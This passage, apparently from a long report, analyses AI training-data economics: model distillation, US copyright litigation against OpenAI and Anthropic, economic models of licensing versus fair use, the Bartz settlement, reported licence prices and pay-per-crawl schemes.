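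EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that disclosures from the government and Anthropic do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. The number of exchanges a company had with a lab's model shows how much text it collected. Finding out how much that text improved the company's own model would require training that model with and without the text.

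Academic researchers have run small experiments of this kind, with conflicting results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, which impressed human raters at first, but more careful tests showed little improvement in accuracy on tasks outside the training examples. Muennighoff and colleagues got a much bigger effect in *s1* (2025). They trained a capable open model on just 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from one of Google's models, which roughly doubled the open model's score on a competition maths exam.

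The difference probably comes from the student models and their training examples. The 2023 models started out weak and were trained on ordinary chat answers, while the later one was already good at mathematics and was trained on full reasoning. If so, distillation helps most when a company is already close behind, and those are the companies a lab has most reason to fear. A company would also still need computing power and skilled engineers to build a good student model before distilling.

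Investors disagree about how this affects profits. Jay Ritter, an expert on initial public offerings, told Osmonbekov that doubts about Anthropic's future profitability would probably outweigh any benefit from looking strategically important. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, compared the copies to used cars and said that American businesses did not yet trust Chinese models. The House committee's finding that these models are widely used across the American economy is evidence against that claim.

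Anthropic's sales were still growing fast in the quarter after the alleged Alibaba campaign ended, so any damage had not yet shown up in its sales. That quarter may have been too early to tell, because it takes time to train a distilled model, release it and win customers.

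## The view that paid licences would entrench the largest labs

Some government lawyers, economists and civil liberties campaigners worry that copyright rulings will price out the cheaper rivals that benefit AI labs' customers. They argue that if training on copyrighted work required a licence, OpenAI and Google could afford one but a start-up could not. A court win for authors would then protect the companies they sued from competition.

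### The Justice Department's warning

The US government took this position in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI on 1 September 2026, in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). The government is not a party to the lawsuits, and the judge can ignore its advice. It had apparently never taken a side in a case about AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

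The filing is mostly about fair use doctrine and spends one paragraph on competition. The department wrote that only the largest technology companies might have enough capital to pay for licences, which would give them "an oligopoly on LLM training", meaning that a few companies would control the training of large language models. It added that most of the fees would go to big, established news organisations, because they have published the most text. Small publishers would lose a cheap tool, such as a model that can illustrate an article for a writer who cannot afford a photographer.

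The department narrowed the claim in a footnote, where it took no position on whether licensing is practical. It said only that compulsory licences would at least slow innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US copyright. This disadvantage is separate from the problem facing start-ups, because even a fee that treated every American lab equally would raise their costs compared with those of Chinese labs.

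The filing also notes that the president has encouraged Congress to consider ways for copyright owners to license their work collectively. The administration mainly objects to judges imposing licences. The Copyright Office had been more hopeful about licensing, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Office described the voluntary market as still developing and suggested considering collective schemes if gaps remained.

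The department offered no evidence for its prediction of an oligopoly. Its paragraph gives no licence prices or start-up budgets, and no official from the antitrust division signed the filing. But Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* agrees that a ruling against fair use would entrench the biggest AI companies, even though it says this Justice Department has no credibility.

### Flat fees and royalties

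Whether licences would shut out small firms depends heavily on how sellers price them. Suppose a large lab earns $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's current rate, and a new competitor earns $500 million. The table shows what each would owe under three kinds of charge.

| Charge | Large lab | New competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat licence fee of $1 billion a year | $1 billion (2% of revenue) | $1 billion (200%) |
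| Royalty of 2% of revenue | $1 billion (2%) | $10 million (2%) |
| Minimum statutory damages for 100,000 registered books | $75 million (0.15%) | $75 million (15%) |

The flat fee would cost the new competitor two years' revenue for every year it trained models. The royalty would take the same share from both companies, and a start-up with no sales yet would owe nothing. The Justice Department's warning is therefore a strong argument against large flat fees but a weak one against royalties.

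However, a lab would probably pass some of a royalty on to customers, because it owes the royalty on every sale, whereas a flat fee does not change the cost of serving one more customer. A royalty also takes a larger share of profit from a company with thin margins. A royalty of two per cent of revenue would take a tenth of the profit of a company that keeps 20 cents of each dollar, and all the profit of a company that keeps two cents.

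Sellers have some reason to charge small labs less. A newspaper can license the same archive many times at little extra cost, so it gains by offering a start-up whatever price the start-up can pay. But if a large lab paid a publisher extra for exclusive rights, a new competitor could not license the archive at any price.

The last row of the table matters even if nobody sells a licence, because the range of statutory damages is the same for small and large companies. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims in *Bartz* and keep operating, but the new competitor in the table would need three years' revenue to pay the same amount.

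Supporters of fair use also point to cable television and the video recorder, which copyright owners once tried to stop. Lawfare cites both as cases in which American courts kept copyright from blocking a newcomer. The Supreme Court let cable systems carry broadcasters' programmes without paying, because the systems brought the signals to viewers who could not otherwise receive them. But in 1976 Congress made cable companies pay for some of those programmes at rates based on their receipts, with easier terms for small systems, and the industry kept growing. The cable example therefore supports a well-designed royalty about as well as it supports free use.

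### The cost of finding every owner

Even a cheap licence costs money to arrange. Sag, the law professor whose brief calls licensing at internet scale impossible, argues in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that licensing can work for millions of rights but not for billions. It works for ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters. He accepts that labs will pay for access to some concentrated, valuable sources such as Reddit, but says the deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of the data frontier models need.

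Suppose a lab wants to train on web pages that belong to 20 million people and is willing to pay each of them a dollar. If finding each owner and agreeing terms costs $25 in staff time, the lab will spend $500 million to pay out $20 million. That $500 million is 1% of annual revenue for a large lab that earns $50 billion, and all of it for a new competitor that earns $500 million. Paying a royalty instead would not help the competitor, because most of the expense is the staff time, not the payments to owners.

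The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, makes a related argument about shared data in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), which supports the defendants in the *Mosaic* case. The plaintiffs, who are authors, wanted the fair use defence to depend on whether the developer had lawfully acquired every copy in its training data. EFF replied that start-ups and academics rely on large public collections that other people assembled. At least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the public web and gives the copies away.

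A start-up that downloads Common Crawl avoids the cost of collecting web pages itself, but it cannot check who owns each page. The collection holds more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes), some of which Common Crawl gathered more than a decade ago. EFF argued that under the authors' rule, a developer would have to trace and pay all those owners and leave out works whose owners nobody can find, and that only a few very rich companies could attempt this.

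Small developers use Common Crawl and could lose it, which is better evidence about competition than anything in the Justice Department's filing. But it doesn't show how many of them would have failed without Common Crawl. A court could also protect them more narrowly than EFF wants, for example by treating a company that downloads a public collection in good faith differently from one that seeks out pirated books.

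Sag's argument is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's. If nobody can license the web, the largest labs' money gives them no advantage in licensing it. They might still benefit in other ways. Google and Meta hold enormous amounts of material that people have posted on their services, and every established lab has models it trained before any new rule. If a court required licences from now on but left existing models alone, today's labs would have models that no newcomer could lawfully reproduce.

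### Gans's model

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has analysed what happens when bargaining is impossible. Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a huge number of creators and a single AI company. Events happen in this order:

1. A planner, standing in for Congress or the courts, chooses the copyright rule.
2. Each creator decides how much to spend on the quality of their work, and the AI company decides how much to spend on the quality of its model.
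3. Everyone learns how much the finished model harms each creator.
4. The creators and the AI company set their prices.
5. Consumers buy.

The harm comes from what Gans calls leakage, the chance that someone who has bought the AI product can get a creator's work out of it without paying the creator. If that chance is one half, the creator earns half as much from the work.

Gans gives three reasons why creators and the AI company cannot agree on licences in advance. The company trains on too many works to negotiate over each one. Neither side can easily tell how much a particular work improves the model. Bargaining also often breaks down when each side knows things the other doesn't. Without licences, the company trains on none of the creators' work under the strictest copyright rule, because the damages would be too high. If there is no copyright, it trains on everything and pays nothing.

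Each rule damages one side's incentives. Strict copyright gives creators more reason to produce good work but leaves society with a worse model. Free use improves the model, but creators invest less because they expect to lose sales. In the version of the model with specific formulas, free use produces more total benefit when

γ > L² / (2(1 − L))

Here L is the average leakage, between 0 and 1, and γ (gamma) measures how much good training material lowers the cost of building the AI model. For free use to do more good than strict copyright, γ has to exceed about 0.006 if 10% of creators' work leaks on average, 0.25 if 50% leaks, and 1.6 if 80% leaks. The threshold at 50% leakage is low, because when γ is 0.25 the creators' work reduces the cost of building a model of a given quality by only about 3%.

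The bar is low partly because of the formulas Gans chose. In his example, the AI product already accounts for eight-ninths of the total benefit under strict copyright, when the training data contains no creators' work. Small improvements to the product can therefore outweigh large losses to creators. The direction of his result is more useful than the numbers. Free training looks best when training depends heavily on the material and models rarely reproduce it.

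Gans prefers a third rule to either extreme. The AI company may train on everything, but a creator whose harm turns out to exceed a set threshold can claim the lost profits. With a 20% threshold, a novelist who would have earned $100,000 and lost 30% of it to leakage would receive $30,000, while one who lost 5% would receive nothing. Gans would set the threshold low, provided the AI company could pay the claims and stay in business. Creators would then invest almost as if the AI did not exist, and the company could still use all their work. He compares the rule to a tax on harm rather than a ban.

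Gans calls this a form of fair use, although a lab that wins on fair use in an American court pays nothing. Rijo reports that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI quoted briefs supporting fair use, including one from Gans. But Gans's rule would require OpenAI to make up the loss if the *New York Times* could prove that readers used ChatGPT to get its articles and cancelled their subscriptions. It would give nothing to a novelist who lost readers to AI-written books that copied none of her work, because Gans counts only leakage as harm.

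The model can't show that licences would entrench the largest labs, because it includes only one AI company. But it suggests that basing payments on harm could avoid the problem. A start-up with few users would displace few sales and owe little, so payments would grow with a company's size, much as royalties do.

Copyright owners can also use the model to support their side, because Gans's case for free training depends on bargaining being impossible. That assumption becomes less realistic as publishers and labs sign more licensing deals. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Gans found that copyright protection did more good than free use when a smaller model used few enough sources for the two sides to negotiate.

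### Ross Intelligence

Gans's rule relies on creators suing after they have been harmed, and lawsuits are expensive for small companies. Ross, the legal search start-up that lost in the Third Circuit, is the standard example. Thomson Reuters sued it in May 2020. That December Ross announced it would shut down at the end of January 2021, saying the cost of the lawsuit had left it unable to raise more money.

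Ross closed before any court had decided whether its copying was fair use. The first ruling against it came four years later, when even a win would have been too late to save the business. Legal fees work like the flat fee in the table, since they are about the same whether the defendant earns $5 million or $50 billion. Fair use gives a start-up in this position little protection, because it is a defence the start-up has to argue after being sued. A clear precedent would help small companies more, since investors could then judge the risk before a lawsuit begins.

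Ross is a poor example of what licence fees would do, however, because it had copied a direct competitor. According to Judge Bibas, Ross had asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters had refused to sell one to a competitor, so no royalty rate would have solved the problem. A ruling that general-purpose training is fair use might not have helped Ross either, because the Third Circuit objected to the competing product Ross was building.

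Its case does show one way strong data rights can block a newcomer. A company that owns essential material and sells a rival product has a good reason not to license that material. Most novelists and newspapers are not in that position, since a fee from a small AI lab is extra income for them.

### Who is making the argument

Several of those warning about entrenchment would gain from a ruling for fair use. OpenAI is a defendant, and in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* it accuses the newspaper of seeking an "undeserved payday". Chamber of Progress, which filed the *Mosaic* brief with EFF, is a technology industry coalition whose partners include AI developers. Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, filed a brief in the New York case. The image and video companies Midjourney and Runway also support OpenAI, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary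 judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026).

These interests don't make the argument wrong, but if licences would protect the largest labs from competition, OpenAI should be less keen to avoid them. It resists them partly because it is also fighting in court over copies it has already made. If the court awarded the ordinary minimum damages for each of the publishers' 10.8 million works, OpenAI would owe $8.1 billion, or about two months of its revenue, though the judge might well count far fewer works. OpenAI could sensibly want to avoid paying that much even if the rule requiring it would hurt its competitors more.

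Start-ups do not all agree that licences would ruin them. PayAuthors, which campaigns for writers, reports that some AI start-ups filed in support of authors and publishers. Companies that have already paid for their data have their own reason to take that side, because a ruling against fair use would make their competitors pay too.

Other supporters of fair use have less to gain. Gans notes that at least one of his own books was in Books3, a collection of pirated books that many developers trained on. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo, it thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A court that agreed would let newcomers train without paying for licences, while publishers could still sell licences to reproduce their pages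 in answers.

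## The view that licences can work and free copying entrenches the largest labs

Supporters of paid licences also worry about a market with only a few giant labs, but they blame free copying. They argue that if a court lets AI companies train without paying, those companies can use creative work to build products that compete with the people who made it. The companies with the most computers and customers would gain the most, and those people would have less money to produce more.

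This view has a lot of support in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI. Of the 56 outside briefs Judge Stein accepted, 29 back the authors and publishers, 19 back OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight back neither side, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). The Nobel Prize-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief for the plaintiffs, according to Hendrix. The main publishers' associations and the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, also filed on their side.

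### Why free text might help the biggest firms most

Suppose training on a newspaper's archive for free adds 1% to any lab's revenue. A lab earning $50 billion a year gains $500 million, a start-up earning $500 million gains $5 million, and the newspaper gets nothing from either. Because the two labs pay similar prices for chips, the larger one can buy about a hundred times as much computing power with its gain.

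Kang reports that the Open Markets brief treats OpenAI's unlicensed copying as a competition problem in its own right. In the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2025), Karina Montoya also criticised opt-outs, which put the burden on creators. After an opt-out, a company may stop collecting a creator's work but keep using what it already has. This favours companies that copied early, since a newcomer would find many sites closed to it.

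A firm that controls something publishers need can also get text that a start-up can't. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in 2025, alleging that publishers had to supply material for Google's AI summaries if they wanted to appear in its search results. A publisher can block a start-up's crawler without losing readers. Copyright alone might not solve this, because a publisher that depends on Google for traffic may sign whatever licence Google offers.

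### The supply of new work

A year before the brief, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) published *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, which models news publishers that earn advertising money when readers visit their sites. In the model, digital platforms and AI companies hurt these publishers in two ways. The competitive effect is that readers spend their time elsewhere, which would happen even if the platforms took nothing from publishers. The theft effect is that the platforms use publishers' reporting to attract those readers. AI makes this worse because it merges several sources into one answer, so readers have less reason to visit any of them.

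In the version of the model without false news, the amount of new reporting is

I = ((1 − λ)V / c)^(1/(ε − σ))

Here λ is the share of readers' time that doesn't reach publishers' own sites, V is the value readers put on new information and c is the cost of producing it. ε measures how steeply costs rise as a publisher produces more, and σ measures how much extra reading follows from extra news. If ε is 2 and σ is 0.5, halving the time readers spend on publishers' sites cuts new reporting by 37%, with V and c unchanged. To offset that loss, AI would have to double the ratio of V to c by making news more valuable to readers or cheaper to produce.

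The model leaves out subscriptions, so it fits a free local news site better than the *New York Times*. A licence fee would also address only the theft effect. Copyright rules will not bring back readers who leave newspapers because they prefer talking to a chatbot about something else.

Direct evidence that AI is displacing human work is harder to find. In October 2026 Judge Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones, according to Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI had requested this, arguing that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding, which the author denies. The plaintiffs did not oppose the request.

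### Giving suppliers something to bargain with

Without copyright, a publisher has few ways to make a lab pay. Ziff Davis, one of the New York plaintiffs, claimed that OpenAI broke the law against bypassing technical protections by ignoring robots.txt, the file that lists pages crawlers should skip. Kang reports that the court dismissed the claim because the file's instructions are "merely requests". A publisher can put its articles behind a paywall, but that also keeps out readers who might have seen its advertisements.

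Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) that weak intellectual property rights are more likely to cause market failure in AI than the technology giants' partnerships with labs. He expects licensing to spread if courts or legislatures restore strong rights. He notes that content industries have often found technical and contractual ways to get paid when a new technology arrived, and that large copyright owners have already begun selling licences to AI developers.

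The publishers' associations made a similar case to Stein. Albanese quotes their brief as saying broad fair use ends up "replacing negotiated exchange with uncompensated use". One of the organisations behind the brief is the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences on behalf of many publishers. Its photocopying licences helped persuade the Second Circuit to rule against Texaco in 1994, so it has experience of this kind of market and a direct interest in creating another. STM, which represents scientific publishers, wants labs to train on its members' work "only with authorization, compensation, and attribution", according to AAP, N/MA, and STM's *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) in the *Mosaic* case.

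Whether developers and copyright owners can strike a deal depends partly on the model. In *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (2025), Brent Lutes, the Copyright Office's chief economist, distinguished bounded models, whose training sources are easy to identify, from unbounded ones. Frontier models are unbounded. A tool that suggests plots for one television series after training on its old scripts is bounded. Its developer knows who owns the scripts, so Lutes expects the two sides to reach a deal without further government help. That expectation can fail even for a bounded model. In *Ross*, Thomson Reuters knew exactly what Ross wanted and refused to sell it.

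The economists argued that without legal protection, copiers would undercut a novelist much as Arrow described, but that high prices for existing works make new works more expensive to produce for people who build on them, including AI developers. Lutes concluded that paying creators more than it takes to keep them producing is inefficient. On this reasoning, a publisher's lost fees would justify a licence requirement only if the publisher could show that the money would lead to work that otherwise would not exist. The committee did not recommend a policy on training.

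### Collective licences

Collective licensing is the usual way to reduce the cost of bargaining with many owners. Owners authorise an organisation to license all their works together, and it charges users a fee and divides the money among the owners. Ten labs negotiating separately with 5,000 publishers would need 50,000 contracts, whereas a collective representing all the publishers would need only 5,000 membership agreements and ten licences. The collective could also charge a percentage of revenue instead of a flat fee, which could shut out small labs.

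The saving is smaller when the owners are ordinary people with websites. Signing up 20 million owners at $25 each would cost $500 million. Ten labs could share that cost, but if each lab paid every owner a dollar, the owners would receive only $200 million in total, less than the cost of signing them up. Sag's objection that nobody can license the whole internet therefore still holds, though it is much weaker for books, journals and newspapers.

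Nordic countries have a partial solution called extended collective licensing. Once an organisation represents enough owners of a certain kind of work, the law lets it license similar works by non-members too, though non-members can usually opt out. A lab would get permission for the whole category without finding every owner. The organisation would still have to find the non-members to pay them.

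Collectives have bargaining power only if labs need their permission. The Department of Justice's filing in the OpenAI lawsuits mentions possible legislation on collective rights systems that would not settle whether labs need licences. If judges later decided that training is fair use, a lab could ignore the collective, or pay it only for material the lab couldn't copy freely, such as private archives.

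Antitrust law is another obstacle. Competing publishers who agree on a price are normally breaking the law, however small they are next to their customer. The Supreme Court made some room for music collectives in 1979, when the broadcaster CBS challenged the blanket licences sold by ASCAP and its rival BMI, which let a station play every song in a collective's catalogue for one fee. The Court declined to treat these licences as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no single songwriter could sell anything like them. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine their effects on competition, and CBS eventually lost.

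ASCAP has also operated under a court-supervised settlement with the government since 1941. Its members can still license their songs directly, it must offer a licence to anyone who asks, and a judge sets the fee if the two sides cannot agree. An AI collective with the same terms would have a good argument that it was selling something new. Five national newspapers that fixed a joint price and refused to sell separately would have a much weaker argument, because a lab can easily negotiate with five companies. But publishers would have the most power over a large lab if they could threaten to withhold everything at once, which requires refusing to sell separately.

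### Statutory licences

A statutory licence removes the need to negotiate, because the law gives everyone permission to use a work in a certain way and sets the price or appoints someone to set it. Since 1909, American musicians have been able to record their own version of a song that is already on sale without the songwriter's consent, as long as they pay. Three government-appointed judges now set the rate. Cable companies have a similar arrangement for broadcast programmes.

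A statutory licence would have helped Ross more than a collective could, since owners cannot refuse to sell under one. It would also protect small labs from exclusive deals. However, owners would lose the bargaining power that Barnett and the publishers want to strengthen. A novelist who did not want their work used for training at any price could not refuse.

Pricing a licence would be much harder for a chatbot than for a song. A streaming service can count plays, but nobody can measure with much precision how much one article contributed to a model. Even under the song licence, it is hard to find the people who should be paid. In 2021, American streaming services handed over $424 million in past royalties that they had been unable to match to the right songwriters or publishers.

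### Abundant and scarce data

Economists usually study payment for training data separately from copyright in AI outputs, but *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024; revised December 2025) models the two together. A regulator chooses how much an AI company must pay for training data and how much protection AI-generated work gets compared with human work. Creators with different levels of skill then choose to work by hand, use the company's AI tool or produce nothing. The tool makes creating cheaper, but the quality of the result depends on the AI model.

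The model has two periods, and human work that the company acquires in the first improves the tool in the second, while AI-generated work does not. Yang and Zhang represent competition by assuming that the company offers creators the best deal it can without making a loss. The most skilled creators keep working by hand, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled create nothing. As the tool improves, more people use it.

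The results depend on how much training data exists at the start. When data is abundant, free training produces a better model, raises creators' incomes and benefits society overall, however much protection AI outputs have. Yang and Zhang suggest this describes newer fields such as video generation.

When old data is scarce, an AI company needs new human work to improve its model. Free training can then slow that improvement, because creators produce less by hand if nobody pays them for it. Yang and Zhang give large language models as the example, since their developers have already used most of the historical text. In this case, a regulator who mainly wanted better AI would make labs pay more than a regulator who mainly wanted to help consumers would.

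Copyright in AI outputs also matters much more when training data is scarce. Strong protection makes AI tools more attractive, so more creators switch to them and the supply of human work shrinks. Letting labs train for free then slows AI development. Free training helps development when protection is weak, because more people keep working without AI anyway.

Yang and Zhang's model weakens the case for licences in the United States if the human authorship rule there counts as weak protection of AI outputs in their sense. Under weak protection, the model favours free training even when data is scarce. The case for payment is stronger in countries whose courts protect AI outputs more generously, as some Chinese courts do.

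Li and others, cited by Yang and Zhang, found that prices for AI art projects on major freelancing sites fell by about 32% after a US district court held that AI-generated art had no copyright. This gives some support to the assumption that exclusivity affects what some customers will pay. However, better and cheaper image tools could also have pushed prices down, and freelance art is a small market compared with the labs' sales of programming tools.

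Yang and Zhang's model has only one AI company, so it can't show whether free copying entrenches the largest labs. Its result for scarce data also depends on labs needing fresh human writing. Yang and Zhang say their main findings hold as long as human work improves an AI model more than AI-generated work does. That condition is plausible for news but less clear for mathematics and programming, where labs can train models on problems with checkable answers.

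### Who would get the money

A licence market could pay large rights holders well and most authors very little. The Open Markets Institute concedes that American copyright has often benefited dominant entertainment companies more than the people who create the work. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) suggests that a licence requirement might also create powerful middlemen who collect rights and pass on too little to creators. It adds that companies such as YouTube and Facebook could benefit because they already hold licences to enormous amounts of material.

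Property rights are worth less when there are only a few buyers. Suppose a novel is worth $100 to a lab as training data, and the novelist would take $5 because she has already written it and has no better offer. A lab with little competition can pay her close to $5, which is better than nothing but will hardly help her write another. In the formal model in *Market Design for AI* (2026), a few dominant AI firms push down the prices they pay, and the quality of human work suffers. Blanket fair use also leaves creators with too little incentive, and deciding each case on its facts leaves both sides unsure what they are bargaining over.

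A collective could get the novelist a better price by bargaining for thousands of writers at once, but how it divided the money would matter. Paying per work would favour prolific publishers, while paying by each work's contribution to the model would require a way to measure that contribution.

Payment may not protect creators' sales, either. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a site like Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures and also offers an AI image generator trained on them. The model has two creators, one better than the other. If the site doesn't pay for training data, it has to keep the price of human-made pictures low enough for the weaker creator to make sales. Otherwise she would leave and take her pictures out of the training data.

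If the site must share its AI revenue with creators, it can raise the price of human-made pictures until one of the two creators sells nothing. She stays anyway because her share of the AI revenue covers her costs. Consumers lose, but both creators end up better off, and total benefits rise even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. If the site instead shared the money according to how much each creator's work improved the AI, a weaker creator whose pictures added little might not earn enough to stay.

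The result doesn't transfer directly to OpenAI, which doesn't run the shop where novelists sell their books and can't set the books' prices. But it shows that creators can earn more while having fewer customers. A novelist might accept that arrangement for the money and still dislike it because she wanted people to read her books.

### Whether licences would produce new labs

The claim that free copying hurts the people who supply training data is much better supported than the claim that it entrenches the largest labs. Barnett accepts the first claim but doubts the second. He argues that leading technology companies often lose their position quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone and Android phones appeared. He also sees the deals between cloud companies and AI developers as a useful division of labour, with cloud companies supplying money and computers and developers supplying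 expertise. These deals are usually not exclusive, so he thinks they make it easier for new developers to enter.

A licence rule would give publishers a reason to want more labs, since a seller with several buyers can get a better price. The incumbents might still have exclusive deals, though, and models they had already trained without paying for licences. A royalty on revenue from both existing and new models would reduce the advantage of those older models, but a new lab would still have to pay for computing power and find engineers.

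## What training data costs compared with what labs earn

Training data has so far cost the frontier labs very little compared with their revenue and computing bills. The largest payment to copyright owners, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors, equals about eight days of the company's current revenue. The most expensive news licences with a known price cost about $50 million a year. It is much harder to estimate what the labs would owe if they lost the remaining lawsuits, but the theoretical total is more than a trillion dollars.

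### What Anthropic paid for pirated books

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the *Bartz* settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. It covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The amount per book is about four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages.

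Anthropic paid nothing for most of the more than seven million copies it had downloaded. A book qualified for payment only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered it in time to claim statutory damages. Several Italian publishers asked the judge to add their books to the list, and she refused. Owners of unlisted books can still sue.

In return for the $1.5 billion, owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. They kept any claims over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, and the settlement does not license it to train on the books in future. Anthropic told the court that it had not used any of the pirated files to train a model it has released commercially.

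The settlement also shows what it costs to find copyright owners. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential claimants and expected to spend about $15 million on the whole job, or roughly $25 per claimant. By mid-April, owners had claimed 91% of the listed books. Spending $25 to deliver $3,000 is reasonable, which is encouraging for collective licences covering books but doesn't address Sag's objection about the web.

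Lawyers for the authors asked for $187.5 million in fees, and the judge cut that by about $86 million, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Authors and publishers will share most of the rest of the $1.5 billion settlement. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the first of which was $300 million in October 2025 and the last of which is due in September 2027, Silicon Canals reported. The terms are not yet final because several people have appealed against the approval (Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026)).

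Owners of 1,802 books opted out of the settlement by the deadline, and about a hundred authors have since sued Anthropic separately over nearly 500 works, according to an announcement carried by Eagle Country. They want up to $150,000 for each work, or about $75 million in all. The settlement would have paid about $1.5 million for the same number of books.

### What labs pay for licences

A training licence lets a lab use material to adjust a model's parameters, while a display licence lets a chatbot fetch, quote or summarise it when answering a question. Many news deals include both, so it is hard to tell how much of the price is for training.

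Few buyers or sellers publish their prices, so most of the figures below are press estimates. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the prices for News Corp's deal with Meta and for OpenAI's two Indian deals. The other figures come from the sellers or from reporting in 2024 and 2025, much of it by the Wall Street Journal, Reuters and Bloomberg.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
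|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | Training and display |
| News Corp and Meta | up to $50 million a year | Use in Meta's AI products |
| New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Training and display |
| Dotdash Meredith (magazines) and OpenAI | at least $16 million a year | Training and display |
| Times of India's publisher and OpenAI | about $5 million a year | Terms not published |
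| Indian Express Group and OpenAI | about $3 million a year | Terms not published |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years, half to the author | Training |
| Wiley (academic books) and two buyers | $44 million in total | Training |
| Shutterstock (stock images) and several technology companies | $25–50 million each at first | Training |
| Freepik (stock images) and two buyers | 2–4 cents an image | Training |
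| Video makers' unused footage | $1–4 a minute | Training |
| Reddit and Google | about $60 million a year | Training and display |

Universal and Warner settled lawsuits against the music generators Udio and Suno in late 2025 and licensed their catalogues to them, but did not announce the sums.

Prices range from a few cents for a photograph to thousands of dollars for some books. Photographs sell for so little because developers want millions of them and other agencies can supply similar ones. HarperCollins offered its book deal only for selected nonfiction titles whose authors agreed. Reddit earns more from Google than most newspapers earn from any lab, although it doesn't pay for a newsroom. It has an unusually large collection of users' answers to each other's questions, adds to it every minute and controls the feed that delivers it.

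Buying and scanning printed books would cost a lab far less than licensing them. At the HarperCollins rate, licensing 500,000 books would cost $2.5 billion for three years, or about $830 million a year. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a lab could instead buy printed copies and scan them, which at $20 a copy would cost $10 million once. Anthropic bought and scanned books, and had disclosed no licensing deals when it settled with the authors (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*). Unless another court rejects Alsup's reasoning, a lab has little reason to buy an ordinary book licence except to avoid a lawsuit.

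Some of the money in existing deals is for avoiding lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company, Tobitt reports. The prices in these deals are therefore a poor guide to what training rights would cost once the law is settled. If Judge Stein finds that OpenAI's training was fair use, the training part of a news deal will lose most of its value, but current articles and private archives will still be worth paying for. If he rules for the publishers, those that have not yet sold licences can ask for much more.

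### Charging by the page and sharing revenue

Large deals suit companies the size of News Corp. A local newspaper or a gardening site has too little text for a lab to bother negotiating, so several companies have built systems that set a price automatically.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced a pay-per-crawl system in July 2025 that lets site owners admit, block or charge each AI company's crawler. When the owner charges, the crawler receives a "payment required" message with the price. If it repeats the request with an agreement to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the owner.

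At one cent a page, crawling a billion pages would cost $10 million. Anthropic spends about that much on compute every two and a half hours. A price that seems trivial to a lab could still be worthwhile for a site that crawlers visit often, but a blog with 300 pages would earn $3 for each full crawl.

A crawler can ignore robots.txt, but with pay-per-crawl Cloudflare can withhold the page. This fails if a crawler disguises itself as an ordinary reader, or if a lab gets the same page from someone who copied it earlier. The payment is for access to the page, so it doesn't by itself settle what the lab may do with the text afterwards. In September 2025, Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed a separate standard, Really Simple Licensing, which lets a site state those terms in a form crawlers can read. A site can use it to request payment each time a crawler visits or each time a model uses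 the site's material in an answer.

Under revenue sharing, publishers receive a percentage of what an AI product earns. In August 2025, the AI search company Perplexity announced that it would give publishers 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription, and set aside $42.5 million to start the scheme. A million subscribers would generate $48 million a year for publishers, slightly less than Meta may pay News Corp alone.

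Revenue sharing works best for displaying articles in AI answers, because the software can track which articles it fetched and divide the money by use. A scheme for training would need a cruder measure, such as word counts.

### What a court could award

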